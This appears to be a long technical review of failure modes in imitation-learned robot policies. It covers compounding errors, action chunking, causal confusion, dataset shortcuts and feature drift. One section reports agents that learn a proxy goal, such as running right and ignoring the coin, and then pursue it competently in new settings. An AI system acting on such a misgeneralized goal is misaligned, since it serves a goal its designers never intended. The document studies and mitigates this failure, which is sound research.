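The first condition is doubtful for robots, because a person demonstrating a grasp may rely on things the camera doesn't show. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examined imitation in tasks that the learner can only partly observe. The error of behaviour cloning depended strongly on task length, while DAgger's depended on it less. The paper suggests that the main cause is misspecification, meaning that no candidate policy matches the expert, rather than a shortage of demonstrations.

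### Continuous actions

The analyses above count each action as either right or wrong. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a robot's commands are real numbers, which a network almost never reproduces exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner fits a function to within about 1/n from n perfect samples, yet has no chance of matching it exactly at a new point. If every inexact match counts as wrong, ε is 1 and the bound is useless. The analysis needs to account for the size of each error and how it changes over later steps.

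Suppose the gripper's distance x from its intended path changes by the rule x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t). After 50 steps, an error of 1 mm grows to 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 mm, enough to miss the cup. Better training that reduces the initial error to 0.1 mm would delay this by only about 24 steps. If the factor were 0.9 instead, the 1 mm error would shrink to 0.005 mm after 50 steps, and even a new error of 1 mm at every step would never add up to more than 10 mm.

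The factor depends on the policy as well as the robot, because a policy that steers back towards the path lowers it and one that overcorrects raises it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a cloned policy can amplify errors even when the robot's dynamics damp disturbances, both by themselves and under the expert's control. They assume that:

- the dynamics and the expert are smooth and deterministic
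- the learner doesn't know the dynamics and has only the demonstrations
- the learned policy is smooth and uses only the current state, and any randomness in it is the same in every state.

Under these assumptions, in some tasks a learner can reach an error of order ε_n on the expert's states, but its error when it acts is at least of order min{1.05^T · ε_n, a constant}. For T = 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 131. The result holds for any training method, including reinforcement learning from recorded data, because it restricts only the form of the policy.

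The proof uses two systems that need conflicting corrections but produce identical demonstrations. An expert who never drifts sideways never demonstrates how to correct a sideways drift. The learned policy will still respond in some way when it drifts, and a response that damps the drift in one system amplifies it in the other. If the dynamics can be unstable, the factor rises to 2^T, again up to a cap, and no choice of policy avoids it, provided the system has enough dimensions.

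Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their stable example. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse when run. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system damped them and they contained no harmful feedback. The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that cloning fails like this on an ordinary grasp.

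Dividing actions into bins, as OpenVLA does, makes it possible to count exact matches again. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyses this approach. Binning alone doesn't remove the problem, because the rounding error can also grow exponentially.

### Committing to several actions

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that executing actions in chunks can stop the exponential growth of errors. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own error, so it can't amplify that error, and a system that damps disturbances shrinks it in the meantime.

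Suppose, as a simplified case, that the system shrinks an error by 10% per step and each reaction of the policy triples it. If the policy reacts at every step, the error grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. If it reacts only once every 11 steps, each 11-step chunk multiplies the error by 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94, so the error dies out. The chunk length needed for errors to shrink grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which each reaction multiplies them. Beyond that length, the error in execution is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is.

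Chunking fails when the system doesn't damp errors. In the example with a factor of 1.1, the error would keep growing uncorrected throughout the chunk. Zhang and colleagues argue that robot arms usually damp errors if the policy outputs target positions, because a fast low-level controller then pulls the arm towards each target. According to *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026), the growth of cloning errors also depends on that controller's gains, which set how strongly it pulls.

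The 2025 experiments tested this on a simulated task of hanging up a tool. The expert was a deterministic network with access to the full state, so hidden information and human pauses couldn't explain any benefit. The learned policies predicted chunks of 4 to 32 actions and executed anywhere from one action to the whole chunk. The number of actions executed mattered more than the number predicted. Slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, but very long ones lowered it, since executing 32 actions at 20 per second means going about 1.6 seconds without a new observation. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without that kind of position control, chunking severely hurt performance.

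### Other explanations for chunking

The usual explanation for the benefit of action chunks, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer opportunities to compound its errors. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation with delayed policies. These choose a new action at every step, so they make as many decisions as an ordinary policy, but they base each action on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives success rates in percent, using the best chunk length and the best fixed delay.

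| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO, delaying observations works about as well as chunking actions, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation is closer to the training distribution because less error had built up when it was recorded. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, they prove that chunks and delays of k steps have the same upper bound on error over T steps, of order (k+1)^(T/k) · ε, whereas the error of a policy that acts on the current state can reach 2^T · ε. With T = 100 and k = 10, these factors are about 10¹⁰ and 10³⁰, so the bounds can be used to rank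 the methods but not to predict a success rate.

Human pauses are also part of the explanation. Demonstrators often stop briefly after gripping a drawer handle, and a policy that uses only the current image can't tell how long the pause has lasted. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only half the benefit of chunking, but a random delay recovers most of it, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an effect like averaging over several predictors.

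The damping that the 2025 proof requires also appears to be uncommon. In twelve simulated manipulation tasks, Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action and tracked the deviation for 24 steps. When the remaining actions were replayed unchanged, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states and clearly grew in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the states. The rest showed no clear change. The median growth rate was between 0.6% and 2.6% per step, far below the 10% in the example above. However, on the eight tasks from two of the three benchmarks, the deviation grew by about 10% or more per step in the fastest 5% of states.

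Most of the growth came early. The deviation clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states over the first eight steps and then tended to level off, so a steady exponential describes a whole run on these tasks poorly. Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped the growth but rarely reversed it. Goyal injected only one error per run, so the measurements don't show how repeated errors add up.

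### Noise in the demonstrations

Noise injection changes the data instead of the policy. While the expert controls the robot, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each executed command but records the command the expert intended. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recording includes those corrections. Zhang and colleagues collect half the demonstrations this way and half without disturbances. They prove that the error in execution is then at most of order T times the error on the demonstrations, even when the robot's dynamics are unstable. They assume that the expert can stabilise the robot and that the expert, the learned policy and the dynamics are all smooth.

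Using the disturbed commands as training labels, as if the expert had intended them, was catastrophic in HalfCheetah. Training only on disturbed runs can leave a permanent error, because the policy may never observe the exact path the expert follows without noise. In the experiments, though, the proportion of clean runs made little difference once there were enough disturbed ones. Contact is harder for the theory to handle, because the forces on a gripper change abruptly when it touches a cup. Noise also works poorly with long action chunks, because the network must predict corrections to disturbances that haven't happened yet.

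Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, in runs of 300 steps. They trained five policies per setting and evaluated them on 100 runs. In HalfCheetah, strong enough noise needed only one round of data collection to perform about as well as DAgger and DART, which adjusts the noise to the learned policy's errors. Stronger noise generally worked better up to a limit, which was lower in Humanoid because the robot falls over if the disturbance is too large. DAgger sometimes did worse in Humanoid because the early policies produced poor runs to learn from.

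### What the theory leaves out

All of these results model the policy as a single function from states to actions and assume an error rate without explaining it. The bounds are therefore the same for a policy that has learned where the cup is and one that relies on a shortcut with the same error rate. They also don't cover how the policy's features change in states the expert never visited. The policy may still act well in those states, but there is no guarantee. When the gripper is two millimetres off course, for example, the policy may produce almost the same features as before and a good correction, or it may not, and the bounds can't be used to predict which.

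The theory also assumes that the policy starts in states the expert visited and drifts away from them. If the camera has moved before the task begins, the first image is already unfamiliar, so the policy can fail on its first action, before any error has compounded.

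## Why do policies rely on cues that later stop working?

Suppose the cup stood on a blue coaster in every demonstration. "Reach for the cup" and "reach for the coaster" then give the same action on every recorded image, so both rules have the same training loss and do equally well on held-out recordings from the same table. They give different actions only when the cup and the coaster are in different places.

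Several rules often fit the training data for control this way, and the loss measures only fit. Which rule the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others. The coaster is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in the training data but has no effect on which action is right. If the coaster is easier to pick out than the cup, the network may well learn to rely on it.

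### The brake light

In behaviour cloning, this problem is usually called causal confusion, after *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both networks fit the recorded driving well, but only the second drives well on the road.

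A wrong rule can score well on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes during one stretch of 30, and a light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is 99.8% accurate. When a network that learned this rule drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on.

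More information made the policy worse here because it included traces of the driver's last action. A driver who is braking now will probably be braking a moment later, so these traces help predict the next action, and the network learns to use them rather than ignore them. This works only while the expert drives. Once the policy drives, the traces reflect its own actions, and its low error rate on the expert's states no longer shows how well it will drive.

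De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and in three Atari games, where the action appeared as a digit on the screen. With the extra input, policies needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, adding the digit lowered the policy's error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered its reward in play.

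They also reprint results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but it covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, though these counts varied widely. The driving transformer that Mallak and Maalouf tested also did worse with 16 frames than with one, which fits the pattern, but longer inputs can hurt performance for other reasons.

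### Finding the causes by intervention

Recordings alone can't, in general, show which inputs are causes. De Haan and colleagues therefore proposed an experiment:

1. Train one network on randomly masked inputs. A mask G has a 0 or a 1 for each of the n input features, and the network computes its action from the masked features and the mask itself, f(X ⊙ G, G). It then contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of features.
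2. Run the network with different masks and record the total reward of each run. Alternatively, ask an expert for the right action in the states where the masked policies disagree most.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the mask. This gives each feature a weight, which guides the choice of the next masks.
4. Keep the mask that comes out best.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes within tens of runs. The version that consulted an expert needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, running the policies worked but consulting the expert didn't. In Pong and UpNDown, running the policies removed the whole loss that the digit had caused.

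A mask can remove a nuisance only if the nuisance has its own features. Mixing MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation lowered the reward after the search from −137 to −145 when the search used policy runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert answers.

These 2019 results come from small tasks with deliberately added nuisances. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a larger policy, the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), and called the result Causal-ACT. In simulation, one robot arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to another arm. Every demonstration included six other cubes whose colours and positions never changed, and the researchers removed them for the test.

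With the extra cubes present, ACT completed 89% of transfers and Causal-ACT completed 96%. The table gives success rates (%) without the extra cubes, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each.

| Policy | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Transferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 87 | 54 | 23 |
| ACT, trained with six cubes of varying colour and position | 75 | 59 | 34 |
| ACT, trained with one to six such cubes | 100 | 98 | 91 |
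| Causal-ACT, best mask | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | 91 | 82 | 48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing masked | 10 | 8 | 2 |

ACT still touched the red cube in 87% of runs, so it could usually still locate its target. Most of its failures came later, during the lift and the handover.

A random mask alone doubled ACT's success rate, so part of the gain probably comes from training with missing features rather than from finding the right causes. The search itself is also hard to interpret. With 153,600 image features, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. It also scores masks by reward, and cubes that never change can't lower the reward while they are on the table. The scores would clearly favor masks that exclude the cubes only if some of the search's runs took place without them.

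Chen and colleagues also prove that the expert's rule can be identifiable even when the features depend on one another. This is consistent with the scrambling result, because a rule can be identifiable in principle even when no mask over the available features separates the target from the distractors.

Demonstrations with random colours and positions did better still, with 91% success, but only when the number of cubes also varied. With six cubes in every scene, success rose only to 34%.

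### Robot datasets in fragments

Large robot datasets can contain unintended shortcuts because of how they are assembled, according to *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Of the 182,158 tasks in the part it analyses, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. When three policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, they consistently picked up a Coke can, a task from another.

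The analysis divides whatever determines an observation into task-relevant factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors v, such as the viewpoint and background. The right action depends only on u. A shortcut becomes possible when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data, because v then carries information about the action. Xing and colleagues measure the dependence by normalised mutual information:

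Ī(u, v) = 2 · I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a factor, and I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. Ī ranges from 0, when the factors are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

Take two sub-datasets of equal size that share no values of u or v, and suppose the factors vary independently within each. The viewpoint then reveals which sub-dataset a demonstration belongs to, which is one bit, and nothing more about the task. So I = 1. The entropy of u over the whole dataset is the average of its entropies in the two parts, plus one bit for which part it is, and the same goes for v. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the parts, this gives:

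Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

If each factor takes k equally likely values in each sub-dataset, every one of the four entropies is log₂ k, so C = 4 log₂ k and:

Ī = 1 / (1 + log₂ k)

When each sub-dataset has one viewpoint and one task, the viewpoint determines the task and Ī is 1. Ī is 0.5 when k = 2 and 0.2 when k = 16.

The value of I stays at one bit for every k. More variety makes that bit a smaller part of what a policy has to work out, but the policy can still tell from the camera angle which 16 tasks are possible. The bit disappears only if the sub-datasets overlap.

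Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on Ī that falls to zero when the two parts share all their values. This bound holds only if shared values are equally common in both parts, a condition they don't state. Suppose that in one part, 99% of demonstrations use the left camera and, independently, 99% have the cup on the left, while in the other part both figures are 1%. The parts share every value, so the bound is 0, but Ī is about 0.86. Filming a few demonstrations from the other side therefore still leaves the camera side and the cup's position strongly correlated.

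A network may rely on the viewpoint, even when the instruction predicts the action just as well, because it learns the viewpoint faster. In a linear model whose weights start at zero, the first training step changes each factor's weight in proportion to that factor's covariance with the action. A factor whose values lie farther apart between the sub-datasets has a larger covariance, so its weight grows faster. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do. This may be one reason why the VLAs in Fei and colleagues' tests ignored a changed instruction, though a VLA is very different from a linear model.

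### Making and breaking a shortcut

Xing and colleagues tested the effect of variety and overlap by building pairs of sub-datasets from LIBERO tasks in which a robot places a bowl on a plate. Each of two ranges of viewpoints always appeared with its own set of bowl positions. They then swapped these pairings to test three policies: π0, which was already pretrained on robot data; MiniVLA, a smaller VLA; and Diffusion Policy, which takes no instruction.

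All three policies went from complete failure to some success as the viewpoints within each part became more varied or the two viewpoint ranges moved closer together. The policies began to rely less on the shortcut before they learned to do the task properly. Increasing the number of bowl positions per part from one to as many as five helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy. The researchers chose the viewpoint ranges to capture the transition from reliance on the shortcut to robustness, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

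Adding variety to the training data can also create a shortcut. MiniVLA's success on the swapped pairings dropped to zero when the number of training viewpoints increased from 2 to 10, one for each task. The viewpoint now identified the exact task, whereas previously it had only narrowed the choice.

They repeated the test on a real arm with two cameras and two bags, keeping both bags on the table throughout. Each bag was the target in 20 demonstrations, and a different camera filmed each bag's demonstrations. After fine-tuning on these, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials when the cameras were swapped. Human raters scored each trial 1 if the policy clearly followed the shortcut, 0.5 if it was unclear and 0 if it did not. The average score was 0.6.

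Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, lowered that score to 0 and raised success to 75%, without showing either original bag from its missing viewpoint. Generating the missing views with an image model lowered the score to 0.15 and raised success to 55%. Each condition had only ten trials, so the difference between the two remedies could be due to chance. The third object also added training data, which may account for some of its benefit.

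Another remedy is to edit the objects in the images instead of the viewpoint. Software cuts the target out of each image, fills in the background and pastes in an object from the other sub-dataset. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation, where the policy still mostly followed the shortcut. The researchers report no success rates for this method, so it may have changed which object the arm reaches for without improving the grasp.

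### Too few training environments

In reinforcement learning, a policy can fail in new environments even if it relies on the right cue. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a map that marks the enclosure. After enough practice in a few zoos, the robot reads every training map perfectly, so it learns to use the map. If it misreads the maps of new zoos more than 5% of the time, it would have done better to look through the windows.

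The map accurately shows where the otters are, so it is not a shortcut. But limited training leaves uncertainty about how the robot should read new maps, and training does not reward the robot for accounting for that uncertainty.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrated this with a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has up to 20 guesses to label it correctly, losing one point for each wrong guess. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard RL algorithm. On a new picture, it either guessed right the first time or repeated the same wrong guess.

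Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 points on average. An agent that tries the labels in order of probability loses 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and loses about 1.7.

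In training, the picture determines the label, so the problem is fully observed and a fixed answer to each picture is optimal. On a new picture, several labels are consistent with what the agent has learned, and it can't observe which one is correct. That makes the problem partially observed. Ghosh and colleagues call it an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed decision process whose hidden part comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge. If M is an environment and D the training experience, the expected return of a policy π at test time is:

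J(π) = E[J_M(π)], with M drawn from P(M | D)

A good policy must therefore do well on average over all the environments that remain possible. A policy can be optimal in nearly all of them and still do badly on average. For example, an action that earns 1 point with probability 0.99 and loses 200 with probability 0.01 averages −1.01 points, so doing nothing is better.

One remedy, LEEP, trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns to each action and rescales the results to sum to 1. A penalty keeps each policy close to the combined policy. Where the four disagree, the combined policy spreads probability over several actions.

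The test used four Procgen games with 200 training levels and five training runs per method. LEEP had higher returns on new levels than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of its random starting policy. This did not happen with LEEP. Four policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

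LEEP is a rough approximation because it represents the uncertainty with only four policies, and its derivation assumes policies without memory, which can't rule out answers they have already tried. Ghosh and colleagues argue that better representations can't fully solve this problem, because it comes from what training optimises. A better encoder could still help by reducing how often the map reader is wrong.

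### The right skill and the wrong goal

Sometimes a policy keeps its skill in a new environment but uses it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the policy does nothing sensible. In CoinRun, an agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level but at a random place in the test levels. In the test, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

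Getting the coin and going right earned the same reward in every training level, so this is the coaster problem again, with a goal instead of an object. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. An agent trained in a maze with cheese in the top right corner needed more variation, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

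A further test checked whether the agent had learned to "go right" or to "go to the end wall". The agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases. So the actor had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, although both were trained on the same levels.

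Langosco and colleagues call such behaviour goal-directed if the pursuit of some reward explains the agent's path better than an arbitrary fixed policy does. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of goal-directedness of 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in large environments. A robot arm that moves smoothly to where the cup used to be looks similar to the first policy, but nobody has made the calculation for the VLAs that do this.

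The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a policy that plans using a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. Improving the model makes the policy more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

It is hard to predict which of several possible goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also used mazes and convolutional networks, but found that shape usually mattered more. Which feature matters more evidently depends on the particular shapes and colours.

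The study trained 108 agents, each on one goal object or on two in succession, and tested their choices in unfamiliar mazes between all 276 pairs of 24 objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Agents trained in two stages kept their first goal after the second stage, even when that stage rewarded something else. If the two goal objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. The order of training therefore affects which cue a policy uses, even when the final task is the same.

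Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why rare counterexamples may not be enough to stop a policy from relying on a proxy. Let α be the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it can accept this one whenever α ≤ ε. With α = 0.01, a policy that ignores the cheese loses at most one hundredth of the maximum return. The theorem shows that training can accept such a policy but not that training will find it, so it is compatible with the large effect of placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun training levels.

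Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return on a level. An adversary chooses the levels with the largest gap, so a policy that ignores the cheese is trained on more and more mazes where the cheese is away from the corner. A policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return under any distribution of the available levels. In grid worlds, policies trained with existing methods of this kind pursued the wrong goal less often than policies trained on randomly drawn levels, but the methods didn't eliminate the problem.

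The guarantee holds only if the reward is correct in the unusual levels and the simulator can produce those levels. If the simulator only generates mazes with the cheese in the corner, the adversary cannot select one with the cheese elsewhere.

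## What happens to a network's features when the input is unfamiliar?

A policy that reaches for the coaster can fail on an image full of familiar objects. An unfamiliar image adds another problem, because the encoder may turn it into features the action head never received in training.

If the encoder outputs 512 numbers, every observation becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. The training observations fill only a small region of that space, and training adjusts the later layers to produce good actions there, but not elsewhere. Representation drift is the movement of features away from that region when the input is unfamiliar.

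An unfamiliar input can also produce features that are within the region covered in training but represented something else there. Moving the camera can cause this, and the action head then outputs a well-formed reach to the wrong place.

The features of different situations can also overlap. *RARA* (2026) plots the visual features of a π0 policy trained on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. Five tasks from DROID are well separated, while five from RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, fall into one compact region. The plot shows only the directions in which the features vary most, so the RoboCasa tasks may still differ in other directions.

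### Measuring drift

The simplest measure is the feature norm, the length of the feature vector z:

‖z‖ = √(Σ zᵢ²)

The norm of a feature vector doesn't measure its direction. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have norm 5, but the action head may respond to them very differently.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from the mean μ of the training features, scaled by their covariance Σ:

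D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 in training and another, unrelated feature has one of 0.1. A change of 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation in the first feature and ten standard deviations in the second. Measuring distance from the training mean in standard deviations fails when the training features form separate clusters. If the clusters lie around −5 and +5, the mean is 0, so an input at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though it lies in the empty space between them.

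The distance also can't reflect a change in the input that the encoder discards. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), classifiers trained on a single domain, such as photographs, can become insensitive to a change of domain, and distance-based detectors then miss it.

An unfamiliar input can move a network's features far from their usual values without causing harm, because much of that change may have little influence on the output. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits a classifier's features into components that affect the output most and components that affect it least. When inputs differed greatly from the training data, the components with the least effect separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the full features did.

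Another approach compares the features of matched pairs of images, for instance by cosine similarity. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) holds the simulator's state fixed, changes the appearance and measures how much the features change. A perfect score doesn't show that the features are useful, because an encoder that produced the same features for every image would also get one. Pairs from two camera positions are harder to interpret, since the features may need to change for the policy to locate an object.

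*It's Not Just More Demos* (2026) instead compares the predicted actions in each pair, which ignores drift that doesn't affect the action. However, two similar predictions may both be wrong.

*VANE* (2026) measures drift across whole sets of images. It computes the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, between a VLA's visual features on test images and on training images. The distance was 0.330 for the WidowX test suite and 0.262 for the Google Robot suite. These distances rank the suites by drift but do not establish how much drift the policy can tolerate.

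Feature drift and failure occurred together in one experiment in *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025). A cloned robot policy worked with table colours close to those in training but failed with very different ones. A shift detector flagged both the raw images and the policy's features, so the encoder had kept information about the colour.

### Outputs move towards a constant

Many researchers expected networks to give erratic and overconfident answers to unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that the outputs often move towards a constant instead. The constant is usually close to the best guess a network could make without any input:

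f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the correct answers in the training data, and ℓ is the training loss. Kang and colleagues call f* the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, it is each class's share of the training data.

The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches in place of photographs, blurred faces, skin images from patients in another country and reviews by different users. The networks were convolutional networks and transformers, trained with three loss functions.

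A simple classifier, trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, measured the size of each shift. Its score is 0.5 if it can't distinguish them and 1 if it always can. The higher the score, the closer the networks' outputs were to the constant, fairly consistently across the datasets and losses.

The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the others. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would bring the outputs closer to the constant.

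### Why the signal shrinks

Each layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b that is the same for every input. Features from training inputs lie mostly in the few directions that W responds to strongly. Features from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so less of their signal reaches the next layer.

For example, suppose a layer has the weights (1, 0), so it responds only to the first of two features. A familiar input with features (3, 0.1) produces a signal of 3. An unfamiliar input with features (0.5, 3) produces a signal of only 0.5, although the two vectors are almost equally long. If each layer passes on 60% of the normal signal, only about 8% remains after five layers, and the biases largely determine the output.

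Kang and colleagues checked these steps in a small network for handwritten digits and a 20-layer network for photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, a smaller share of the features lay in the directions with the largest weights. The signal shrank in the later layers, and the effect grew with each layer. They found the same trends in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the features.

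Setting the signal at a late layer to zero gave an output that closely matched the best constant prediction, both for a classifier and for a network trained with squared error.

Their theory covers a simpler case, deep binary classifiers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If such a network is deep and wide enough, training makes its weight matrices nearly rank one, so only a few directions carry the signal. If the last layer has a bias, the training examples closest to the decision boundary determine the value of that bias. The bias approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set.

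Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't forget the nullspace!*, found a related failure in image classifiers on five datasets. Data from a new domain fell in the nullspace of the learned features, the directions that don't affect the result. Projecting the intermediate features onto the directions most useful for training accuracy consistently improved performance on new domains.

### When outputs don't move towards the constant

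Adversarial inputs had the opposite effect. On digits altered to fool the classifier, the features were larger than normal in every layer and the outputs moved away from the constant. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search for such inputs pushes the features in directions with large weights.

When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but away from it if they contained impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The noise made the network predict higher ages. It may have learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, a shortcut that noise can trigger.

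*Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation can diverge, because they extend the last linear piece of the function they learned. It argues that a plausible constant output is in some ways more dangerous than divergence, because a wildly wrong output is easier to notice.

All these tests concern single predictions, whereas a robot's output affects its next input. If a policy outputs target positions, a constant output would move the arm to an average posture, where the next image may be more or less familiar. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning and RL to future work, so their results are a plausible but untested explanation for some robot failures.

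### How the loss determines the fallback

Suppose a car learns to steer from images of an expert's drives through forks in the road, each with a sign showing which way to go. The expert steers −20° in half of the recordings and +20° in the other half. Fog then makes the images so unfamiliar that the network outputs the single steering angle that best fits all the recordings.

The average of two good actions can be a bad action that the expert never took. If an expert avoids a divider by steering +20° half the time and −20° the other half, the constant output that minimizes squared error is 0°, which steers straight into the divider. Its average loss is 20² = 400, whereas always steering +20° has an average loss of (0² + 40²)/2 = 800.

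Gammelli and colleagues list squared error, absolute error, hinge loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence as losses for behaviour cloning. The table gives the fallback for four common losses.

| Loss | Best constant | At the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean | 0° |
| Absolute error | The median | Any angle from −20° to +20° |
| Cross-entropy over steering bins | The share of each bin in training | 50% for −20°, 50% for +20° |
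| Gaussian likelihood | The mean and the variance | 0°, with a standard deviation of 20° |

With cross-entropy, the car avoids the divider by taking one of the two roads, but it takes the wrong one half the time. With the Gaussian loss, it still steers towards the divider, but the large standard deviation could trigger the brakes. The constant also depends on the whole training set. If most recordings came from straight roads, the most common bin would be 0°, and a car that chose the likeliest bin would hit the divider under cross-entropy too.

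Kang and colleagues used this effect to make a classifier more cautious. The classifier earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining.

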